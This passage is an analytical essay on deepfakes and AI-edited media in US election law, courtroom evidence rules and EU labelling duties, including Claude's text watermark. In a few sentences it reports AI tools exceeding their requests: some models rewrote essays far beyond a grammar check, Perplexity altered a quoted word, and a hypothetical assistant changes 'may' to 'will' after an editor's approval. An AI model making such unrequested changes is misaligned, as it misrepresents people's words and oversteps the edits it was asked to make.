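These conditions exclude nearly everything in the Talarico case. The March film came out almost eight months before the general election, and "King James" was online by 9 September, about eight weeks before it. The border clip changed Talarico's meaning more than the reading of his posts did, but it was not a deepfake, because he really spoke those words. A label also makes intent harder to prove, since a defendant can cite the words "AI GENERATED", however faint, as evidence that he was hiding nothing. Common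 Dreams adds that the law covers only state races, which would exclude a US Senate race whatever the date.

The ban covers only the 30 days before an election because a fake released on the last weekend leaves no time for a correction, and a short ban restricts less speech than a permanent one. But people also remember ads they saw in June. Tuquero (2026), *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, quotes Zelly Martin, who teaches communication at the University of Tampa, as saying that "a lot of the damage" from the early ads would come before the law applied. Texas legislators proposed dropping the 30-day limit and requiring labels on paid political content made with AI, but those bills failed.

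Talarico answered "King James" with his own video, saying that he had tried to ban such deepfakes and that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". The ad apparently stayed up into the final month of the campaign, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) still linked to it on Paxton's account on 21 October. The law's wording does not make clear whether leaving an old video online counts as distributing it within 30 days. CBS News projected that Talarico had won the seat. Nobody knows how many votes he would have had without the ads, so his victory does not show that they failed.

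Another Texas race did produce a criminal complaint. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, went to the police in September over two AI ads from the incumbent, Dan Patrick. She argued that state law bans deceptive video so close to an election, and Patrick's camp replied that the ads were obvious parodies (Leggio, 2026, *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal*). The ban seems not to have applied yet, because the vote was still six weeks away.

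Other states rely more on labels. By June 2026, more than 30 states had some law on AI-generated media that applied to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide. Most of these laws require a clear visible or audible notice. Colorado and Washington also require a notice in the file's metadata, the descriptive data attached to the file, where it might survive if someone crops the picture. A few states prohibit some deepfakes outright.

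### The free-speech objection

American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind, and speech does not lose that protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, partly because other people could expose the lies by responding. A state that wants to punish a political video therefore needs a very good reason and a law that restricts little other speech.

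California's attempt failed that test. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign ad in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said that such videos should be illegal, and signed two laws that September. AB 2839 restricted materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before a vote. It allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the largest other text in the video. AB 2655 required large online platforms to block or label such content.

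Kohls sued, and in October 2024 Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento suspended most of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The law could punish content likely to harm a candidate's prospects even if the candidate could not have won a libel case over it. Kohls also complained that the label would fill his screen and ruin the joke. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, holding that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

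Those rulings do not bind courts in Texas or anywhere else outside Mendez's own cases. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota refused Kohls's request to suspend that state's ban. The Minnesota law covers only videos realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, so his labelled parodies did not seem to fall under it. A law that narrow probably has a better chance of being upheld than California's did, though it would still have to survive a challenge from someone whose videos it covers.

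Opponents of these laws also make the practical argument that officials who decide which political videos are deceptive will be tempted to start with the other party's. Paxton himself was attorney general of Texas in 2026, although local prosecutors normally bring misdemeanour charges there. Newsom, who signed California's laws, has since posted an AI video of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs.

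The best argument against relying on "more speech" is that a correction may not undo the impression a video leaves. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that viewers might still feel negative emotions about a public figure after seeing him do something bad in a video they knew to be synthetic. If she is right, the same argument applies to labels, which also work by telling people what is false. The argument would justify a ban better than a disclosure rule, but courts are least likely to accept a ban.

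### When the joke is obvious

The law on satire is older and more settled. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a cruel mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell seemed to describe a drunken encounter with his mother. No reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact.

Viewers can tell without a label that many of the Texas ads are fabricated. The San Antonio Current describes one of Patrick's ads, in which Goodwin proposes a brisket tax and a "nostalgia surcharge" at a football game. In another ad, from the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, Talarico wears a dress and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" from *The Sound of Music*.

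The lyrics list "changing the gender of all your offspring" among Talarico's favourite things, but Tuquero reports that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Satirists usually exaggerate a position their target holds, whereas this ad gave him one he had rejected. The ad is unfair in the way a hostile cartoon can be, and the right response is to point that out. The synthetic face adds little to the unfairness because viewers know the performance is fake.

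The March film has a weaker claim to the same protection. A "dramatic reading" is a familiar comic format, but the joke works only if viewers know that Talarico is not the performer. Satirists can show that by making the scene absurd, as the crayon does, or by telling viewers plainly. Paxton's primary ad showing his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic congresswoman disclosed the satire clumsily, with small text at the end that labeled "certain video" as AI satire without identifying which.

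### 220 videos

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. By 11 October 2026, it had found more than $137 million spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI, Rogelberg reports. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported a total of $187 million, with about 90 percent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. The Texas Senate race alone drew about $500 million in advertising of all kinds, according to Shamy (2026), in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics*.

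More than 70 percent of the 220 videos did not disclose the use of AI. The real share may be higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that the researchers find such ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which makes labelled ads easier to find than unlabelled ones. The count also includes videos that use AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, so the 70 percent figure does not measure how often a candidate appeared to say something he hadn't said.

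Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker that he worries less about voters believing fakes than about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as fake. The Talarico ads make such dismissals easier. After "King James" came out, Talarico's spokesman told the San Antonio Current that Paxton was using deepfakes "to literally put words in James' mouth". That was true of the phrase "six genders", but Talarico had said "God is nonbinary". A voter who heard only the complaint could reasonably have concluded that Paxton's campaign made up that quote too.

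## Edited recordings in court

In an American court, a party who offers a recording must first give the judge some evidence that it is genuine, and the other side can challenge it. Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence are most relevant to edited recordings. They apply in federal courts, and most states have similar rules.

### Authentication and the original

Suppose a resident recorded the clinic director's remarks on his phone, and one side in a lawsuit wants to use the recording as evidence. Under Rule 901, that side must *authenticate* the recording by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. The judge doesn't have to believe that it is genuine. The resident could testify that he made the recording, or someone who knows the director could identify her voice. The standard is low because the jurors will hear any dispute about the recording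 and can reject it themselves.

Voice clones have made the second method much less reliable. The director's brother could honestly identify a good clone as his sister's voice, so his testimony would show only that the recording sounds like her.

Rule 1002 requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording itself, so a typed transcript normally isn't enough. A companion rule allows an accurate copy unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the copy would be unfair. The resident can therefore hand over a copy of the file and keep his phone. Rule 1002 doesn't stop another resident from testifying about what she heard at the meeting, even though the recording is probably better evidence than her memory.

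### Half a confession

An authentic recording can mislead a jury if the jurors hear only part of it. In a hypothetical case, a shop assistant tells a detective, "I took four hundred dollars out of the till. My manager told me to, because the delivery driver wanted cash." The prosecutor plays only the first sentence, so the jurors hear a confession to theft.

Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require the judge to admit any other part, or any other statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. The assistant's lawyer can therefore insist that the jurors hear the second sentence immediately. Otherwise she might have to wait until her turn to question the detective, or until the defence presents its own case days later, when the jurors may have made up their minds.

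Until recently, some federal courts let prosecutors keep the second sentence out as *hearsay*, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. A defendant generally can't introduce her own earlier words in her favour, though a prosecutor can use them against her. A prosecutor could therefore play half of an answer and object to the other half. An amendment that took effect in December 2023 ended this by allowing the part that completes the statement into evidence despite a hearsay objection. It also extended Rule 106 to unrecorded spoken statements, so the assistant has the same protection if the detective recalls her words from memory.

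The judge still decides what fairness requires. If the assistant said an hour later that she had never stolen anything, the judge might well leave that out, because it doesn't change the meaning of her first sentence. The jurors are free to disbelieve her story about the manager.

Rule 106 applies the meaning test promptly. Talarico's spokesman, by contrast, had to hope that voters who saw the clip about the welcome mat would also see his post about the lock. But the rule can't help when somebody has added words. If an editor inserts "not" into the director's statement that she is confident about the grant, her lawyer has no missing part to play. He has to show that the recording is false, preferably by finding the original.

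### A sharper video in *State v. Puloka*

Joshua Puloka killed three people in a fight at a bar in Washington state in 2021. He said he had tried to calm things down, then fired in self-defence and hit two bystanders by accident, according to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the unaltered clip was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version because its expert considered the original blurry and low-resolution, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*.

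Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels* reports that the expert had used Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro, an ordinary editing program. Topaz's software enlarges and sharpens a picture by predicting finer detail from patterns it learned in other footage. The prosecution's forensic expert testified that the tools had added roughly sixteen times as many pixels as the original frames contained.

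Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version in March 2024. Washington courts apply the *Frye* test, which allows evidence from a new scientific method only if specialists in the relevant field generally accept the method. As Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains, McCullough held that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not accepted the software, although the defence could show that film-makers used it widely. The distinction is sensible because film-makers want a picture that looks good and seldom need to know whether a sharp edge was really there.

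In the ruling, McCullough wrote that the software used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" belongs in the picture, Gizmodo reports. McCullough also worried about confusing the jury and about a "time-consuming trial within a trial" over how the model worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024).

Puloka's side had a reasonable argument that a man accused of three murders should have some latitude, and that the prosecution could have exposed the software's faults by cross-examining the expert. But jurors who have seen a sharp picture may find it hard to disregard it when they watch the blurry original. Excluding the enhanced video also hurt Puloka less than it might have, because the jury could still watch the original. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an expert who had tested a similar tool on footage of known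 events might persuade another judge.

### Clearer detail and invented detail

Software can enlarge a picture without inventing anything important. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100 and 140, a simple program puts a pixel of 120 between them, an average that anyone could check by hand. The new pixel contains no information beyond the other two, and the enlarged edge stays soft. An AI enlarger might choose 100 or 140 instead, making the edge sharp because edges in its training footage were usually sharp. This will often be right, but if the blurred shape is a man's hand, the sharp edge could look like a finger or the barrel of a gun, and the original footage may not contain enough information to determine which was there.

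The number of added pixels is therefore a poor guide to whether an enhancement is trustworthy. What matters more is whether the detail came from this recording or from the model's experience of others. The same distinction applies to speech:

| Treatment | Source of the sound | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the volume | This recording | Noise gets louder too |
| Filter out a steady electrical hum | This recording, without a narrow band of pitches | Small, if the band is narrow |
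| Reduce background noise | This recording, without whatever the software treats as noise | A faint consonant disappears |
| Regenerate the voice as clean speech | A model's prediction, based on this recording and other people's speech | A clear consonant that nobody spoke |

Noise reduction is a borderline case. It adds no new speech, but removing the faint "t" from "can't" could reverse a sentence.

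Regenerating a voice is even riskier. Traditional telephone lines carry little sound above about 3,400 hertz, and much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that. On a recorded call, "I gave the money to Sarah" can sound very much like "I gave the money to Farrah". A program that rebuilds the missing high frequencies has to produce one consonant or the other. If it produces a clear "s", the jurors will hear "Sarah" and won't know that the original recording was ambiguous.

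Detectives could still use the cleaned-up version as a lead, for instance by checking both women's bank accounts. At trial, the prosecutor should play the original and let an expert explain why it fits both names.

### Christopher Pelkey's AI statement

At a sentencing hearing in Arizona on 1 May 2025, a judge watched an AI-generated video in which Christopher Pelkey, who was dead, appeared to say things he had never said. Gabriel Horcasitas had shot Pelkey, a 37-year-old US Army veteran, in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury had convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. In *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, Martinson (2025) reports that nearly 50 people sent the court written statements on Pelkey's behalf and ten spoke.

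Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had spent two years listing things to say at the hearing but got stuck when she tried to write her statement. In an NPR interview carried by WBHM as *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses*, she said she kept hearing what her brother would say. She wrote a script from his point of view and had AI produce a video of him speaking it.

The court knew that the video was synthetic. The figure on screen introduced itself as a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI" from his picture and voice profile, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the later appeal decision. But the synthetic Pelkey later called the video "a true representation" of who he had been and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." The video also included real footage of Pelkey.

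Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and treated it as Pelkey's, saying it reflected the character he had heard about that day. Still, he seems to have kept in mind who made the video. PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar* (2025) quotes him telling the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it". Lang then imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine and the defence for seven.

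The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction on 30 September 2026 but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one. The state argued that Pelkey's sister knew him well and that the script matched a statement he had written, which his brother had read to the court. According to Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state also argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister.

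The three appeal judges replied that the video "does not reflect actual events". They contrasted it with photographs from an earlier case that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Arizona's supreme court had thought those photographs close to the limit, but they recorded something that happened. The judges wrote that the AI video "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and the victim's own voice, and added, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026) notes in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the judges did not object to the real footage.

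They were right about the attribution. Wales can still read the same words aloud as her own belief about her brother, and she told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is prepared to do so: "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will." Justice White similarly advised reporters with patchy notes to drop the quotation marks and report the conversation in their own words.

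The finding that the video harmed Horcasitas is less convincing. The video showed Pelkey forgiving him, and Lang remarked that he "didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence" but imposed it anyway. Perhaps the forgiveness made Pelkey seem a better man and his death a greater loss. The appeal judges admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video affected the sentence, though they had "no question it played a role". Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Lang refers to it several times in the remarks quoted in the decision.

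In 2025 the law professor Maura Grossman saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video, partly because a judge rather than a jury was watching. Wales points out that courts also took years to accept photographs. The comparison makes the video look better than it should, because a camera records what is in front of it, and nobody could have filmed Pelkey forgiving the man who killed him. As of October 2026, the court had not set a date for the new hearing, which Lang is due to conduct.

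### Two draft rules for AI evidence

Neither of these state courts had a special rule for AI. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the rules, has drafted two such rules. One covers output that everyone knows came from AI, and the other covers suspected deepfakes.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert to explain it. For example, a police officer might testify that a program matched a disputed voice to a clinic director's, though he only ran the program and doesn't know how it works. The prosecution would have to show that the program had enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to this recording. Human experts' testimony already has to meet those requirements.

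The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Baker Botts reports that the draft drew more than 70 written comments, many of them critical. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because judges can already apply the expert-witness rules to complex computer analysis (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, pointed out that the phrase "machine-generated evidence," taken literally, would include a computer printout (WLF, 2026).

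The foundation also feared that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence, presumably by giving parties an official way to avoid using an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this". In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to refer to "artificial intelligence", to require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and to make the party offering the evidence warn the other side. But it decided to consult technologists before publishing the new version for comment.

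Draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, would work in two steps. Suppose the director's opponent plays the recording with the inserted "not", and the director says AI produced the word.

1. She would have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated all or part of the recording. Simply calling it a deepfake would not be enough, but a second resident's recording without the "not" probably would be.
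2. Her opponent would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A witness who recognised her voice would not ordinarily be enough.

The first step protects genuine recordings from baseless attacks, which can also mislead a jury. The committee cites a case in which a judge set aside a verdict because a defence lawyer had told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". But the first step could be hard for someone who has no second recording. A detector's result would give that person only weak support, since most detectors perform poorly on edits made with unfamiliar tools.

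The draft also applies only to fabrication by generative AI, the kind that creates new content. A splice made with ordinary software could change a recording's meaning just as much, but the recording would still only have to meet the low standard of Rule 901. The committee has asked for advice on extending the draft to all AI, but that still wouldn't cover a simple cut.

The best reason to wait is that few judges have reported the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen respondents said they had dealt with deepfake issues. But that figure can't include fakes that fooled everyone in the courtroom, so it is less reassuring than it seems.

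In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted a video that supposedly showed a real witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice, blurred face and repeated expressions, concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. She did not need a special rule to do this, which supports the committee's caution, but the fake was crude. A better one might have required the second step of the draft rule.

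IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that by October 2026 OpenAI and Meta were also warning that deepfakes could be a challenge for American courts. The committee scheduled a symposium on both drafts for that October. Neither draft is in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years, even if the committee revives it.

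Shelving Rule 707 would probably do less harm than shelving the deepfake rule. McCullough applied a test that long predates AI to an openly enhanced video, and other judges can do the same. But groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union say that prosecutors are already using AI output without experts in criminal cases, where a poor defendant may be unable to hire an expert to contest it.

### Keeping the original and showing the work

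An examiner can avoid many of these disputes by preserving the original file exactly as she received it and working only on a copy. She can also calculate a *hash*, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, as soon as she receives the file. Changing even one bit will almost certainly produce a different hash, so a matching hash months later is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since. It can't show that the file was authentic when she received it, but a provenance record attached to the file may help establish its earlier history.

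She should then log every step in order, with the software's name, version and settings. For the clinic recording, an entry might read "removed hum at 60 hertz, then raised volume by 6 decibels". Another examiner can repeat those steps on a fresh copy and compare the results. The jury should also have access to the untreated recording, so that anyone who doubts an enhanced word can listen for it there.

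Getting the same result twice doesn't prove it is right, because a speech model run with identical settings may turn the same muffled consonant into the same clear "s" every time. The second examiner should also test the software on recordings whose words she already knows, with similar voices and noise levels. If it turns "Farrah" into "Sarah" in one of those, the lawyers shouldn't rely on it to identify who got the money.

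## The European Union's labelling rule for edited media

The European Union (EU) tries to inform audiences about edited media before a court has to rule on it, through Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Companies that build AI tools must mark what the tools produce, and many of the people who use those tools must disclose deepfakes. The marking duty exempts routine editing, so whether a tool's output must be marked depends partly on whether the edit counts as routine.

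### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

The second paragraph of Article 50 applies to *providers*, the companies or other bodies that put an AI system on the market under their own name. If the system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, the provider must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (full text in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Software reads this mark, and the audience may never see it.

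The fourth paragraph of Article 50 applies to *deployers*, who use an AI system professionally. A deployer who makes a deepfake must disclose "that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated", but does not have to explain what was changed. If a broadcaster inserted "not" into the clinic director's statement that she was confident about the grant, the caption "AI-manipulated audio" could satisfy the rule.

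The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts, explain that content can be a deepfake even if its maker did not intend to deceive anyone. They also tell deployers to consider everyone likely to see the content, so a clip that would fool only the children or older people among them may still be a deepfake.

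Text falls outside that definition, even if it badly misquotes someone. A separate duty covers AI-generated or manipulated text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has controlled it, and someone holds editorial responsibility. According to the guidelines, the review must include fact-checking, and a substantive AI edit after the editor's approval cancels the exception. A newspaper would therefore have to label an article if it let an AI assistant change "may" to "will" after approval, but not if its editor had properly checked the altered article and missed the change.

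The deployer must still disclose a deepfake in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This addresses much of the complaint that a large label ruins a joke. The guidelines interpret "evidently" strictly, and the ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain. That rule requires a label that is hard to overlook, unlike the faint one on the Talarico video.

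Private individuals can be exempt from the disclosure duty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of answers to common questions, says that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media is not a deployer, unless the activity regularly earns money or is otherwise professional. A resident could therefore post a doctored recording of the director without a label and not breach Article 50, though the tool's provider would have to mark the file and other laws might protect her.

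### Which duties apply now

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. It did not delay the disclosure duty, and both duties are now compulsory. The amendment also postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

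Deployers don't have to label deepfakes made before 2 August, but an AI-generated article written before that date needs a label if its publisher releases it afterwards and no exception applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Providers and deployers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that independent experts drew up the code. According to the Portuguese law firm PLMJ, the code's marking methods include digitally signed metadata and a hidden *watermark*, a pattern in the content itself that software can detect.

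### The editing exemption

A provider does not have to mark output to the extent that its system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or does not "substantially alter the input data" or its "semantics" (what the material says). Because of the words "to the extent", the exemption depends on the edit rather than the product, so the same chatbot can be exempt when it corrects a comma but not when it writes an essay.

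The exemption is similar to a test of whether an edit changes the meaning, but it also refers to the input data. Read literally, it would not cover a faithful translation, which replaces nearly all the words. But the European Commission lists AI translations of text among the exempt edits, so it evidently gives more weight to meaning than to the number of words changed.

The guidelines are stricter than the American libel test in another respect. They treat an edit as more than routine if it materially affects the content's "meaning, style or intent". Perplexity replaced the union leader Sharon Graham's word "savage" with "drastic", which would probably not count as a mere correction under the guidelines because it changed her style.

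A libel court also compares the published words with what the speaker said, whereas the exemption depends on how the tool's output compares with what the user supplied. If a reporter pastes in a transcript that already misquotes the director, an assistant that only tidies the punctuation is exempt, and the misquotation remains. If the exemption doesn't apply, the provider must mark the output, but nobody has to correct it.

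The table applies these rules to five edits.

| Edit | Must the provider mark it? | Must a professional user disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from the director's recording | No, if her words and meaning survive | No |
| Correct "fail" to "fails" in her quotation | No | No |
| Change "may" to "will" in her quotation | Probably | Only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest without proper human review |
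| Dub her into Spanish in a cloned voice | Yes | Usually |
| Insert "not" into her recording | Yes | Yes |

The guidelines give the example of a radio broadcast whose producers adjust volume and noise without changing the words or the speakers' "way of speaking", which is not a deepfake. Because delivery must stay the same as well as wording, the exemption would not cover software that made a calm director sound panicked. It also would not cover a noise filter that erased the "t" in "can't", though the filter's developer could hardly know that this had happened.

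The changed hedge is harder to classify. The guidelines exempt polishing that leaves the meaning alone, but they don't cover words such as "may", and they leave what counts as "substantially" to be judged case by case. A provider might argue that one altered hedge in a forty-page report is too small to count, but that argument is weak when the edited text is a twelve-word sentence about closing a clinic.

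The guidelines treat translation and voice cloning differently, even in the same dub. The Spanish script is exempt, but they require a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice. They exempt customised voices that help people with disabilities communicate, since the software only conveys what the user wanted to say. Whether the director's dub is also a deepfake depends on whether listeners will think she spoke Spanish, which is less likely if her English remains audible underneath.

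Article 50 does not cover misleading edits made without AI, so an editor who joined two remarks by hand, as in the *Panorama* film, would not have to label the result under it. If an AI tool made the same splice, the provider would probably have to mark it, because the guidelines cover composite clips that change how events or facts appear. Both splices would mislead viewers equally, though the EU can reply that this is a law about AI and that broadcasting rules already deal with dishonest cutting.

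### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models to comply with Article 50. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text* explains that the watermark covers every Claude model launched on or after 2 August, and that users can't turn it off. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* quotes the company as saying that the watermark stays in text when people copy and paste it.

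The objection is that the watermark can end up in prose that people wrote themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may trigger detection even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. A student whose essay triggers the detector could have trouble persuading a teacher that she wrote it. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes the watermark. He said he wasn't trying to help anyone commit fraud, but disliked how Claude watermarks text.

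Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. A language model often has several acceptable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally a random number determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine this instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but somebody with the key can test whether they fit the pattern it produces.

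A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the amount of editing matters. Suppose the key assigns each word a score of 0 or 1. Words that a person chose average 0.5, and words that Claude chose average 0.6. For a text of n words with total score S, a detector can calculate how far the total lies above chance:

z = (S − n/2) / (√n / 2)

| A 500-word text | Expected total | z |
|---|---|---|
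| A person wrote all of it | 250 | 0 |
| Claude changed 10 words | 251 | 0.1 |
| Claude rewrote half of it | 275 | 2.2 |
| Claude wrote or translated all of it | 300 | 4.5 |

About one unmarked text in 70 would have a total of 275 or more by chance, and about one in 200,000 would have a total of 300 or more. Ten corrections would be undetectable.

This supports Anthropic's main reply to the objection, which is that proofreading leaves very little for the watermark to attach to because nearly all the words are the writer's. The company also says that the mark contains nothing that could identify a user, and that around 190 organisations have signed the code of practice. It applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region.

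The reply is convincing when a writer gets back her own essay with ten corrections. But some models in the student-essay experiments rewrote far more than a grammar check required, so a writer who asks for a modest edit can get back a heavily watermarked text. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Translations are also watermarked, since Claude chooses every word. A Portuguese researcher who writes a paper herself and has Claude translate it into English will receive a strongly watermarked text, although the Commission's guidelines treat translation as exempt.

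The exemption lets providers leave such text unmarked but doesn't forbid marking it. Anthropic would also struggle to exempt individual requests, because a user could have another assistant write an essay and then ask Claude to "proofread" it by rewriting every sentence. The watermark's strength depends on how many words the model chose, while the legal exemption depends largely on whether the meaning changed. Changing "may" to "will" probably requires a mark, but no detector could find one in a single word. A careful translation doesn't require a mark but gets a strong one because the model chose its words. Anthropic has warned against treating detection as proof of authorship, a mistake a teacher or employer might make.

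### What a provenance record lists

A file can carry a more detailed history than a watermark does. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, lets software attach a signed provenance record to an image, video or sound file. Suppose that the device recording the clinic director and the program used to edit her both support it:

1. The device creates a record stating where the file came from. It includes a hash of the recording and a digital signature that other software can verify.
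2. When an editor opens the file, the editing program lists the original as an *ingredient* of the new version.
3. The program adds entries for what the editor did, under standard names such as "opened", "trimmed", "dubbed" or "edited". It can also state that AI generated some of the material.
4. The program calculates a new hash, signs the new record and keeps the earlier one as part of the history.

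If somebody later changes the sound with a program that ignores the standard, the hash will no longer match and checking software will report a problem.

However, the "edited" entry doesn't have to contain the word "not". The ingredient entry identifies the original but usually doesn't include a full copy, so a listener would have to obtain one to compare the two versions. The signature proves only who vouched for the record, not that the director was telling the truth, or even that the device was recording her rather than a loudspeaker.

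Provenance records are easy to lose because they sit in the file's metadata. A screenshot of a picture or a phone recording of a loudspeaker creates a new file without the record, and many websites strip metadata from uploads. A forger can also delete the record. To limit these losses, the code of practice requires signatories to keep existing metadata marks when their AI systems transform a file, as far as is technically feasible, and to prohibit users from intentionally stripping them, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. A hidden watermark can survive some copying that destroys metadata, which is a good reason to use both.

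Other records never include edits. The European Commission's guidelines do not require providers to keep a full chain of origin and changes, and the code makes detailed provenance information optional. When Claude produces a supported type of file, Anthropic attaches a C2PA credential marking it as made or processed with Claude, but the credential doesn't show whether Claude created the file or retouched it. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but that adoption across the industry was uneven. Many genuine recordings therefore have no provenance record, so a missing record is poor evidence of forgery.

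### Whether labels change what viewers believe

Article 50 doesn't let deployers rely on these hidden marks to inform the public, so they must add a label that people can see or hear. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 911 people, who were randomly assigned to one of ten label designs or to no label and then evaluated social media posts. The labels made people more likely to believe that AI had generated or edited a post, but did not significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it. People asked to evaluate a post probably look at it more carefully than people scrolling casually, so the experiment may overstate how often the public would notice a label.

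Noticing a label doesn't remove a video's influence either. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with a total of more than 600 people. Participants watched a deepfake in which somebody appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were first warned that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many participants, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt.

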